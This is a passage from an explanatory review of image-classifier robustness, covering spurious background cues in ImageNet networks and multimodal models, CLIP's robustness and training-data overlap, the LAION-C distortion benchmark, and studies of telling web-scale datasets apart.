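The gains are small for the strongest networks, even relative to the errors they still make. The matched direction is approximate, and a pretrained network may represent the cue differently from the robust ResNet-50. SpuFix lowered the robust network's ordinary accuracy by 0.6 points and left most other networks' accuracy almost unchanged. Some of the correct answers that were lost had not been based on the object, which wasn't visible in the cropped test picture.

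The scores may be biased in favour of SpuFix, because the same components were used both for the repair and to choose the photographs. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore collected ten more photographs for each of three cues without using any network to select them. The table shows how many of these photographs the robust network assigned to the class associated with the cue.

| Cue (class) | Before SpuFix | After SpuFix |
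|---|---|---|
| Bird feeder (hummingbird) | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Buildings and canals (gondola) | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| US flag (flagpole) | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The samples are small, but they suggest that the repair works. They also give a rough estimate of how often these cues cause the robust network to misclassify unfiltered photographs.

Singla and colleagues tried to prevent the problem during training. They added noise outside the object in some batches of training pictures and penalised the network for being sensitive to those regions. A ResNet-50's accuracy with noisy surroundings rose from 52.0 to 63.9 percent, and its ordinary accuracy rose slightly. But the test used the same kind of noise as the training, so the result doesn't show that the network would ignore a real feeder.

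### Is the training set or the model to blame?

Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that spurious features are mainly a problem of the training set rather than the classifier. Two results support this conclusion. The cues they found in one robust network also fooled very different networks, and every network trained only on ImageNet-1K scored well below 1. But some of this agreement between networks comes from the filter used to build the dataset, which excluded any photograph that fooled only the robust network.

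The training set is not the only cause of these errors, since networks trained on the same images score differently. In the paper's main results, ordinary ImageNet-1K networks range from 0.803 for ConvNeXt-L, which puts 19.7 percent of the pairs in the wrong order, to 0.882 for VOLO-D5, which puts 11.8 percent in the wrong order. The full list in the appendix has a wider range, starting with ResNet-101 at 0.748, or 25.2 percent of pairs. Changing the model can matter about as much as changing the data, since pretraining ConvNeXt-L on ImageNet-21K reduced its errors from 19.7 to 9.0 percent.

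Higher accuracy doesn't fully explain the range either, since ResNet-101 is more accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary pictures but does much worse on the cues. The filter may explain part of it, because ConvNeXt-B helped select the photographs and the closely related ConvNeXt-L probably shares many of its errors, while VOLO-D5 has a different design. These scores don't show how much of the gap would remain on unfiltered photographs.

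A test without such a filter also found differences between networks trained on the same data. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) cut objects out of ImageNet pictures, filled the holes with an image-editing program and pasted the objects back at different sizes and positions, some onto their own background and others onto the background of a different picture. They compared a ResNet-50 trained on unaltered pictures with one trained by a modern recipe that distorts, blends and partly erases the pictures. The table shows accuracy when the object's bounding box fills about a seventh of the picture.

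| Position and background | Basic training | Modern training |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, own background | 56.5% | 65.7% |
| Corner, own background | 52.5% | 58.5% |
| Centre, another background | 28.4% | 33.3% |
| Corner, another background | 27.4% | 20.0% |

For objects in the corner, switching to another background lowered the basic network's score by 25 points and the modern one's by 38. This difference came from the training recipe, because the underlying photographs and the network design were the same. Fatima and colleagues also cite a 2023 study that found that training data had more influence than the training method, so the recipe may generally matter less than the data.

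The opposite experiment keeps the network fixed and changes how it learns the classes. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) tested several versions of CLIP on misleading pictures that included 50 of the cues from Neuhaus and colleagues. They classified the pictures by comparing CLIP's image features with the class names, and also by training a linear classifier on the features of labelled ImageNet pictures. The linear classifiers relied more on the misleading cues. Since both methods used the same image features, the difference must come from the last step, where the linear classifier can learn whatever correlates with ImageNet's labels.

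Dreyer and colleagues found a similar shortcut in a linear skin cancer classifier built on a medical version of CLIP. When they made the pictures redder, the classifier's accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5 to 59.9 percent, because it had learned to treat a red tint as a sign of a harmless spot. Randomly varying the redness of the features during training reduced the drop from about 21 points to 5.

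The errors seem to depend on both the data and the model. ImageNet makes the feeder a useful cue for hummingbirds, and a network's design and training affect how strongly it relies on that cue. The training set alone explains why so many networks share the same errors, but not why some make twice as many as others.

### Multimodal models and the same 100 classes

Multimodal language models answer questions about pictures in words, and most were never trained specifically on ImageNet's labels. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) tested five of these models on the 100 classes of Spurious ImageNet. For each class, GPT-4 suggested objects that often appear alongside it, and an object detector ranked 5,000 ImageNet pictures from other classes by how clearly they showed each suggested object. The researchers then asked each model whether the class object was present in the 50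 pictures with the strongest cue and the 50 with the weakest, none of which contained it.

| Model | Wrong "yes" with the cue | Wrong "yes" without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.2% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3.2 | 9.0% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2-VL | 12.1% | 0.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 18.4% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 18.8% | 1.9% |

These figures somewhat overstate the effect, because Hosseini and colleagues report only the cue with the largest gap for each class and model, which also selects for chance differences. They warn against using the figures to rank models. Still, the problem persists in Qwen3.5, a 2026 model, which answered wrongly on 6.8 percent of everyday COCO scenes with the cue and 0.3 percent of those without it.

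Changing the instructions didn't solve the problem. A further test on Spurious ImageNet used prompts that told three of the models to concentrate on key details and ignore misleading backgrounds. Wrong answers rose from 9.5 to 16.4 percent for Qwen2-VL and from 12.5 to 24.6 percent for LLaVA. Asking for a description of the picture first reduced these rates to 4.0 and 5.6 percent, but both models then missed more objects that were present, especially in pictures without the usual cues.

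For hummingbirds, four of the five models almost never gave a wrong "yes" because of a cue, with gaps below 1 percentage point. LLaVA had a gap of 32.7 points for petals, a cue similar to the red flowers that led to errors in the ImageNet classifiers. The result doesn't rule out that the other four models rely on feeders, because a random sample of 5,000 pictures from other classes may contain hardly any hummingbird feeders.

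## Models trained on web-scale data and the tests made for them

Researchers designed ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and similar tests for networks trained on ImageNet. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, trained instead on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. CLIP lost far less accuracy than earlier networks when the look of the pictures changed. Researchers have since disagreed about whether it copes better with unfamiliar pictures or had simply seen more kinds of pictures in training.

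### How CLIP learns and classifies

CLIP has two networks, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers and one that turns a text into a list of the same length. OpenAI's announcement, *CLIP* (2021), describes the training task as finding which of 32,768 randomly chosen texts came with a given picture. Training uses contrastive learning, which moves the lists for a picture and its caption closer together and the lists for mismatched pairs further apart.

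To use CLIP as a classifier, someone writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a cow". CLIP chooses the class whose text is most similar to the picture. If f(x) is the list for picture x and t_y the list for class y, the probability of class y is

p(y | x) = exp(cos(f(x), t_y) / γ) / Σ_k exp(cos(f(x), t_k) / γ).

This is the softmax function again, with similarities in place of logits. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, and γ is a constant that CLIP learns in training. Suppose γ is 0.01 and a picture has a similarity of 0.28 to "a photo of a cow" and 0.25 to "a photo of a camel". With only these two classes, CLIP gives "cow" a probability of 95 percent.

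OpenAI compared CLIP with a ResNet-101 that had the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% |

CLIP's lead over ResNet-101 on ImageNet-A overstates the difference between them, because the test contains only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and ResNet-101 has a similar architecture. CLIP's gains on the other tests don't have this problem. Years of work on training methods had produced almost no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet, but CLIP improved on both.

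OpenAI suggested that ordinary networks "cheat" by learning whatever works on the benchmark they train for. To test this, it fitted a linear classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's labels. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10 percent, but average accuracy on seven other datasets didn't improve. The extra accuracy therefore seems to come from patterns specific to ImageNet, which is consistent with dataset bias.

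Avoiding ImageNet's labels can't fully explain CLIP's robustness, though. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that CLIP models become less robust after further training on ImageNet but remain clearly more robust than networks trained on ImageNet alone. One of CLIP's weaknesses also points to the training data. OpenAI found that CLIP could read printed text in pictures but got only 88 percent of a standard set of handwritten digits right, compared with 99.75 percent for people. OpenAI gave this as an example of poor performance on images that the training data didn't cover.

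### Captions, training method or data

CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways at once. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) separately examined five possible causes of CLIP's effective robustness.

| Possible cause | Comparison | Effect on effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training pictures | Whole datasets and random parts of them (earlier studies) | None |
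| Captions during training | The same pictures with captions or with class labels | None |
| Wording of the class texts | More than 100 variations | Gains only where ordinary accuracy fell |
| Contrastive learning | Several contrastive methods, all trained on ImageNet | Little or none |
| Choice of training pictures | ImageNet and a collection from Flickr | Large |

To test whether training on captions explains CLIP's robustness, Fang and colleagues needed images with both captions and labels. Many ImageNet images came from Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. They trained one network on this text, as CLIP does, and another with the same image encoder on the class labels. On most of the shifted test sets, both kinds of network fell on the same line relating shifted accuracy to ordinary accuracy, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the caption-trained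 network from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised its accuracy but left it on the same line.

The best of these networks trained on the original captions got 31.5 percent on ImageNet and 2.7 percent on ImageNet-Sketch, and a difference in robustness is hard to see at such low accuracy. The opposite experiment strengthens the case. It used 15 million Flickr pictures on which CLIP training does produce robust models, but removed most of the language.

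Fang and colleagues started with a network trained only on the pictures, by matching differently distorted copies of the same picture. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names and used any match as a label, which gave labels to only 11 percent of the pictures. After training on these labels, the network scored 35.7 percent on ImageNet and averaged 18.8 percent on the shifted sets. CLIP, trained on all the pictures with their full captions, scored 37.9 and 19.9 percent. The two had similar effective robustness, and both were above the line for ImageNet networks.

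Fang and colleagues conclude that captions help only indirectly, by letting models train on varied pictures that nobody has labelled. They attribute the models' robustness to the greater diversity of those pictures, but they didn't measure diversity or vary it on its own. Their experiments would give the same result if the web pictures were more like the test pictures.

### Removing training pictures that resemble the tests

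Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, examined this question with LAION-400M, a public collection of web pictures and captions. Of ImageNet-Sketch's pictures, 3.1 percent had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04 percent in ImageNet's training set. CLIP was also more accurate on sketches that resembled its training pictures, classifying 35 percent correctly when there was no similar training picture and up to 69 percent when there was a duplicate.

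To measure how much this mattered, they trained new CLIP models on about 200 million LAION pictures plus ImageNet's training set. For each test picture t, they first found its similarity to the closest ImageNet training picture. They then deleted every LAION picture x with

similarity(t, x) > max over ImageNet pictures x′ of similarity(t, x′).

For each test picture, the filtering step removed every web picture that was more similar to it than the most similar ImageNet picture. Applied to six test sets together, the step removed about 12 million pictures.

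| Test set | All training pictures | Closest pictures removed |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.7% | 68.1% |
| ImageNetV2 | 59.7% | 58.6% |
| ObjectNet | 44.0% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 23.3% | 22.2% |
| ImageNet-R | 72.9% | 67.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50.2% | 44.1% |

CLIP kept most of its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch when only the pictures closest to that test set were removed from its training data. It still classified 44.8 percent of the sketches correctly, while an ImageNet-trained network with the same accuracy on the standard ImageNet test set would get about 14 percent right. Close matches therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

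But deleting a sketch of a dog leaves sketches of cats and chairs in the training data, so the model can still learn what sketches look like. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers, removed all renditions, which are images such as sketches and cartoons that simplify or flatten the fine texture found in natural images. To identify renditions, the researchers labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand and used most of them to train classifiers that separate renditions from natural images. At least 6.4 percent of the training set from the 2023 experiment were renditions.

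The classifiers produced one set of 57 million natural images and another of 16 million renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained CLIP models on three sets of 57 million images. They also removed images of the wrong kind from the tests, because several supposed rendition sets, including ImageNet-R, contained natural images.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
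|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on them. The second row shows that the missing renditions caused the loss, because putting some back restored the accuracy even with fewer photographs. The 17.8 percent may be slightly too high, because the filter for natural images had a precision of 98 percent, so about a million of the 57 million pictures could be of some other kind.

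This changes the interpretation of the 2023 result. CLIP needs many pictures in a style similar to the test sketch, but it doesn't need a near-copy of the sketch itself. With enough such pictures, it can apparently combine what it learned about sketches with what it learned about dogs. The 2024 experiments are consistent with this explanation, since models trained on more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions.

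The dispute is narrower for ordinary photographs. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, the model trained only on natural images had about the same effective robustness as models trained on unfiltered LAION data, so renditions in the training data can't explain CLIP's gains on those sets. Some other property of web photographs must explain them, such as a wider range of places, angles and lighting, but neither study isolated it.

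The loss on renditions was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million pictures, which suggests that it would persist with larger sets, but nobody has repeated the experiment with the billions of pictures used to train the largest models. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) independently concludes that overlap with the training data may explain at least part of CLIP's robustness to natural shifts.

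### Out-of-distribution relative to what?

A picture is out-of-distribution only relative to a particular training set. A pencil drawing of a cow is unusual for a network trained on ImageNet, where about 1 percent of the pictures are renditions, but ordinary for a model trained on LAION, where the share is roughly 8 to 14 percent. Two models can therefore have the same accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch even though one generalised to a new style and the other was trained on that style.

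Training on drawings helps a model that will be used to classify drawings, but it makes the model's score on drawings weaker evidence of how it will handle a change that nobody anticipated.

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION for the common corruptions in ImageNet-C and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and compression damage. They conclude that ImageNet-C is no longer out-of-distribution for models trained on datasets like LAION.

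However, a model that has seen some blurred pictures in training isn't necessarily good at recognising them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, report that a medium-sized CLIP model correctly classified 66.7 percent of ordinary ImageNet pictures but only 25.5 percent of corrupted ones. Its average accuracy across ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch was 57.2 percent. Using only the most severe level of corruption, as studies of this kind often do, would partly explain the 25.5 percent figure.

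Huang and colleagues also compared more than 20 methods that adjust CLIP's predictions while it is in use, without using labels. The best method on the four natural shifts raised average accuracy to 63.0 percent, and a different method did best on corruptions, at 30.9 percent. One method that helped slightly on the natural shifts lowered accuracy on corruptions to 3.9 percent.

### The six distortions of LAION-C

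Li and colleagues built LAION-C from distortions so artificial that they should be rare even on the web.

- *Mosaic* divides the picture into tiles and replaces each with a small picture of similar average colour.
- *Glitched* moves random regions sideways and shifts the colour channels against one another.
- *Vertical lines* redraws the picture as short coloured strokes that partly follow its contours.
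- *Geometric shapes* covers it with up to 1,000 circles, squares, stars and other figures.
- *Stickers* scatters up to 1,200 small patches from other pictures over it.
- *Luminance checkerboard* makes alternate squares of a grid much lighter or darker.

Each distortion has five levels. The pictures come from ImageNet's validation set. The task is to sort them into 16 broad classes such as dog, boat and chair, so a random guess is right 6 percent of the time. There are 273 pictures per class, which makes about 131,000 distorted pictures across all classes, distortions and levels.

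The evidence that LAION-C's distortions are new to web-trained models is indirect. Models performed worse on them than on ImageNet-C's corruptions of the same 16 classes, but this may be because some of the distortions hide the object. At the top level, the shapes cover 93 percent of the object and the stickers 92 percent. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. LAION-C is therefore very likely further from web data than ImageNet-C is, but nobody has shown that web data contains none of its distortions. Photo mosaics and glitch art, for example, are popular enough that LAION probably includes some.

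LAION-C ranks models much as ImageNet-C does. Across 40 models, the Kendall rank correlation between the two tests was 0.66, which means that they put about 83 percent of model pairs in the same order. LAION-C's main advantage is that it spreads models' scores further apart. Among nine models pretrained on two billion LAION images, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 27 points on LAION-C, compared with about 10 on other common tests.

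To check that the distorted pictures still contain enough information to be classified, Li and colleagues fine-tuned one large vision transformer on pictures with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2 to 80.6 percent on mosaics, from 51.2 to 93.6 percent on vertical lines and from 24.6 to 67.4 percent on stickers. A network can therefore learn to classify most of these pictures, although it may have learned to use cues that a person wouldn't.

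### People and models on the same distorted pictures

Nineteen students classified LAION-C pictures in a darkened laboratory, giving 11,400 answers in total. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click one of 16 icons. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five levels. EVA and EVA-02 are large vision transformers pretrained on tens of millions of pictures, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are general multimodal models from 2024.

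| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA | EVA-02 | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 48.8 | 53.6 | 42.8 | 34.9 | 28.0 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 70.8 | 78.2 | 65.1 | 46.2 | 20.8 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 53.6 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 37.0 | 18.8 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 76.4 | 54.2 | 60.9 | 21.2 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 40.6 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 7.0 |
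| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 97.2 | 93.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 | 23.4 |
| Average | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 | 66.8 | 54.1 | 50.2 | 19.9 |

EVA and EVA-02 beat the best people by more than 11 points on average, and two CLIP models with further training on ImageNet beat them by 2 to 3 points. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did better than the average person but worse than the best people. The models' lead comes from the shapes, stickers and checkerboards. The best people still beat every model on mosaics, on glitched pictures (narrowly), and on vertical lines at the most severe level.

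The "best person" differs between distortions. Each participant saw only two of the six distortions, so about six people saw each one. People might also recognise more with a longer time limit, and most of the networks had trained on ImageNet photographs of these classes.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) used a gentler test, with a semi-transparent geometric mask over pictures from ten easy classes and no time limit. Six people scored above 93 percent at every strength of the mask and beat all five models. The number of people is small, but the contrast with LAION-C suggests that whether people or models do better depends on the distortion and the viewing time.

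Even where models outperform humans, they may do so by using the background. Li and colleagues suspect this for the stickers in LAION-C, which at the highest level hide nearly all of the object but leave scraps of the scene visible. A network that associates water with boats would do better on these images as a result. A robustness test can thus reward the same reliance on context that causes errors elsewhere.

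The pattern of errors supports the idea that people and models work differently. Li and colleagues measured *error consistency*,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of pictures that a person and a model both get right or both get wrong, and p_e is the share expected by chance. For example, if each is right 60 percent of the time, p_e is 52 percent (0.6² + 0.4²). If they match on 66 percent of the pictures, κ is 0.29. For the real models, κ was mostly between about 0.15 and 0.45, no higher than for older networks.

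Li and colleagues suggest that some models do well on covered objects because they were trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures. Such training can't be sufficient, because BEiT-v2 had it too, and its larger version scored 43.8 percent on stickers but only 11.8 percent on geometric shapes, below the plain ResNet-50.

### More training data or larger models?

Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, to find out how much robustness comes from the amount of training data. Their title refers to adversarial robustness, but their "attacks" are visible changes, such as altered colours, geometric masks, pasted objects, ImageNet-C's corruptions and ImageNet-R's styles. The results therefore don't show whether more data protects against the tiny computed changes used in ordinary adversarial examples.

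They measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share of correctly classified pictures that a model gets wrong after the change. Fitted against the number of training pictures alone, the average rate in percent was

ASR = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(pictures).

Each tenfold increase in data thus goes with a fall of about 3 points. But the models with more data also tended to be larger. A fit with both quantities gave

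ASR = 137.67 − 0.46 · log₁₀(pictures) − 12.53 · log₁₀(parameters),

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network. Going from 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures lowers the predicted rate by 13 points in the first equation and by only 2 in the second. Most of the apparent benefit of data in this comparison came with model size.

The most robust model, with a rate of 10.3 percent, was the largest version of DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million carefully selected pictures. Two models trained on about 155 times as much data came close. Zimmerli and colleagues take this as a sign that selection matters more than quantity. But the 36 models also differ in design and training method, so the comparison can't establish the cause. Among CLIP models of the same design, those trained on more data were almost always more robust.

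This is consistent with Fang and colleagues' conclusion that the number of pictures alone doesn't produce robustness. The two studies differ on model size because effective robustness excludes gains that larger models make on all pictures alike, while the attack success rate reflects many of them.

### Backgrounds that mislead CLIP

Web data has its own correlations. If most web pictures with "cow" in the caption show grass, matching grass to the word "cow" helps CLIP in training, just as it helps a network trained on labels. Tests built around ImageNet's correlations may miss the ones CLIP has learned.

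In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024), Wang, Lin and colleagues built CounterAnimal to test whether CLIP models rely on spurious features. They sorted animal photographs by background and chose two groups for each class, one with a common background and one with a background on which a CLIP model did much worse. For polar bears, the backgrounds were snow and grass. CLIP models of different designs, trained on different web collections, also lost accuracy on the second group. Networks trained on ImageNet lost much less.

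A CLIP model's errors determined which backgrounds went into the test, so the test puts CLIP at a disadvantage, just as ImageNet-A does with ResNet-50. The result therefore doesn't show that ImageNet networks rely less on backgrounds in general. The stronger finding is that CLIP models trained on other collections had the same weakness, which suggests that the collections share the correlation. Larger models and better-selected training data reduced the loss, in line with what Zimmerli and colleagues found for visible distortions.

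### Which tests are near their ceiling

The best models have little room to improve on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. By 2020, the best score on ImageNet-A was already within about 6 points of the human estimate, and a year later CLIP scored nearly 90 percent on ImageNet-R.

Scores of strong models have levelled off near the ceiling on the version of ImageNet-C with 16 broad classes, but the full version with 1,000 classes is still hard for a medium-sized CLIP model without further training. On LAION-C, the luminance checkerboard distortion is essentially solved, with a best score of 98.6 percent. In 2025, the best models classified only a little over half of the mosaic and sticker images correctly.

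The LAION-C scores of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are a poor guide to what current models can do, because both date from 2024 and the general models of 2026 are much stronger. Progress on distorted pictures doesn't imply progress on misleading cues. In the SpurLens tests, for example, such cues still led Qwen3.5, a 2026 model, to report objects that weren't there.

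## Telling datasets apart with modern networks, 2024 to 2026

Today's web-collected training sets are far larger and more varied than the datasets of 2011, which might make them harder to tell apart. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) tested this by repeating Torralba and Efros's experiment, training a classifier to name the dataset a picture came from.

"A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias: Are We There Yet?" (2024) tested whether a neural network could tell which of three collections a picture came from. YFCC holds photographs that people uploaded to Flickr, CC holds captioned pictures from web pages, and DataComp holds captioned pictures from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. After training on a million pictures from each collection, a ConvNeXt correctly identified the source of 84.7 percent of new pictures, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing.

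Twenty machine-learning researchers found the task hard, averaging 45.4 percent accuracy even though they could browse the labelled training pictures for as long as they liked. A network with only 7,000 weights, compared with about 25 million in ResNet-50, reached 72.4 percent.

The result doesn't depend on one particular choice of datasets. Adding Wikipedia's pictures, LAION and ImageNet gives 20 combinations of three datasets, and accuracy was above 80 percent for 16 of them. The other four are those that include both DataComp and LAION, whose pictures were selected from Common Crawl using CLIP. A network could even distinguish ImageNet's validation pictures from ImageNetV2's with 81.8 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 50 percent, although ImageNetV2 was collected by copying ImageNet's procedure.

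### Memorised pictures or general patterns?

Liu and He first checked whether the network had just memorised its training pictures. They drew three "datasets" at random from YFCC alone, so that no real difference existed between them. The network could memorise small sets perfectly, but training failed on larger ones, and accuracy on new pictures stayed at chance, about 33 percent. With the real datasets, accuracy rose from 72.4 percent with 10,000 training pictures per dataset to 84.7 percent with a million. Randomly cropping and distorting the training pictures also raised accuracy, even though it makes memorising harder.

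They then tested whether the network's features were useful for anything else by freezing them and training a linear classifier on them to recognise ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

| Source of the features | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 6.7% |
| Telling three datasets apart | 27.7% |
| Telling six datasets apart | 34.8% |
| MoCo v3, a method that learns from unlabelled pictures | 76.7% |

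Liu and He concluded from these results that the network had learned general patterns, some of them related to what the pictures show. The results support the claim that the patterns are general well, but the claim that some relate to content is weaker, because a pattern can hold for new pictures without having anything to do with what they show. For example, if a website saves all its pictures with strong compression, its new pictures will have traces of compression too.

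To test for such traces, they damaged both the training and the test pictures and trained new networks.

| Change to all pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.7% |
| Strong colour changes | 80.2% |
| Strong noise | 75.1% |
| Strong blur | 78.1% |
| Reduced to 64 × 64 pixels | 78.4% |
| Reduced to 32 × 32 pixels | 68.4% |

Each change should disrupt some traces of processing, but accuracy stayed high. They also resized each test picture to 256 pixels on its shorter side and kept only a central square, so the network couldn't use the picture's original size or proportions. But it could still detect the effects of resizing, which a later dispute centred on.

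### Outlines, captions and lists of objects

In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) studied how the three datasets differ by removing most of the information from each picture and training a new classifier on what was left. Their training was shorter, so the baseline accuracy on unaltered pictures was 82.0 percent.

| What the classifier was given | Accuracy |
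|---|---|
| Original picture | 82.0% |
| Fine detail only | 79.2% |
| Picture compressed and rebuilt by a neural network | 77.4% |
| Object outlines | 73.2% |
| Estimated distance of each point from the camera | 73.1% |
| Map of object types | 69.8% |
| Caption of a paragraph | 66.1% |
| Caption of one sentence | 63.8% |
| Labelled boxes around objects | 61.9% |
| New picture generated from the short caption | 58.1% |
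| List of ImageNet classes present | 52.0% |
| Average colour | 48.5% |

These percentages can't be added or subtracted to give each cue's share, because the cues overlap. A beach scene, for example, differs from a product photograph in its caption, its outlines and its average colour.

The captions are the best evidence that the datasets differ in content, because text has no compression or resizing artifacts. Image processing could still affect the captions if the captioning model mentions blur or misses objects in small pictures. The new pictures in the table are also informative, since the same generator made all of them from the short captions. Differences in how the original websites saved their files could therefore affect the 58.1 percent result for these pictures only through the captions.

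Outlines are less clear evidence because they can reflect how a picture was processed as well as the shapes in it. For example, an edge detector finds fewer sharp edges in a blurred picture. Cutting the pictures into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and shuffling them barely lowered accuracy. Small pieces are therefore enough to recognise a dataset, which also fits either explanation.

Zeng and colleagues also used object lists and language models to describe the datasets. YFCC has more outdoor scenes and groups of people, while DataComp has more products, logos and plain backgrounds. CC falls between them. DataComp's filtering kept pictures that resemble ImageNet's, which may explain why its pictures contain the fewest kinds of object.

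In another test, Zeng and colleagues trained a separate image generator on each dataset. A classifier correctly identified which dataset a generated image came from 77.6 percent of the time, so the generators reproduced much of what distinguishes their training data. This is direct evidence of the generator bias that can distort counterfactual images.

### Traces of the original size

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that much of the signal networks use to tell the datasets apart comes from the images' original resolution. The three datasets differ in their mix of image sizes. DataComp has the most images about 100 pixels across, and CC has the most about 640 pixels across.

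Networks usually need pictures of one fixed size, such as 224 by 224 pixels. Enlarging a 100-pixel square to this size spreads 10,000 pixels over 50,176 positions, so the program fills in most of the values by blending neighbouring pixels, which makes the picture smooth. Shrinking a 640-pixel square leaves about eight original pixels for each new one and gives a sharper picture. A network can therefore use sharpness to estimate a picture's original size.

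Saleknia and Sabokrou trained three networks to tell datasets apart, using 10,000 pictures per dataset and starting from weights trained on ImageNet. The networks were 84 to 87 percent accurate. The researchers then gave them 1,000 meaningless, computer-generated textures at each of two sizes. The table shows the answers of one network, ConvNeXt V2.

| Size of the textures | YFCC | CC | DataComp |
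|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pixels | 80 | 112 | 808 |
| 640 pixels | 264 | 510 | 226 |

The textures have no content, so the large change between the rows shows that the network responds to size. The effect is much stronger at 100 pixels than at 640, where almost half of the answers were not CC. The experiment can't show how much size matters for real photographs, which contain other information the network can use.

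Two further experiments changed the real pictures.

| Network | Ordinary pictures | Resized in two steps | Resizing residues only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 | 84.21% | 70.91% | 88.46% |
| MViTv2 | 86.53% | 68.36% | 89.37% |
| EfficientViT | 85.01% | 71.64% | 88.87% |

In the two-step version, Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank every picture to 112 by 112 pixels and then enlarged it to 224. This smooths all the pictures in a similar way, so the original size should leave fewer traces. The drop of 13 to 18 points is an imperfect measure of those traces because the procedure also removes fine detail that belongs to the content. Saleknia and Sabokrou also acknowledge that it leaves some resizing traces behind.

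A residue is the difference between a picture and a copy that has been resized to 224 pixels and back to its original size, so it shows the detail lost in resizing. A picture that started at 100 pixels loses little, while one that started at 2,000 loses most of its fine detail. The original size is therefore easier to detect from a residue than from an ordinary resized picture, which may be why accuracy rose. Residues also reveal some content, because the losses are greatest along edges and so trace the outlines of objects.

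These experiments show that networks can use size and that it is a strong clue, but not that it is the main one. After two-step resizing, accuracy was still about twice chance. In Liu and He's experiment, reducing images to 64 by 64 pixels removed even more fine detail but lowered accuracy by only 6 points. Their network had a hundred times as many training images, so it may have learned more about content than the networks trained on 10,000.

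Saleknia and Sabokrou also suggest that more training pictures help because they give the network a better estimate of each dataset's mixture of sizes. But in their plots, 2,000 pictures already match the full mixture almost perfectly. A better estimate therefore doesn't easily explain why accuracy kept rising between 100,000 and a million pictures, unless networks need many more examples to learn how to detect size from pixels.

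### How much of the difference is content?

Saleknia and Sabokrou used DINOv2 to measure content alone. DINOv2 is trained to give similar features to differently cropped and recoloured copies of a picture, so its features should depend mostly on what the picture shows. They compressed the features to 20 numbers per picture, grouped the pictures into three clusters without using the dataset labels, and then matched each cluster to a dataset in the way that gave the best score. 46.95 percent of pictures fell in the cluster matched to their own dataset.

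They conclude that most of the apparent difference between the datasets disappears once the effects of processing are removed. However, a linear classifier trained with dataset labels on the same kind of features reached 66.91 percent accuracy. The gap could mean that the classifier detected traces of processing or that clustering missed real differences in content.

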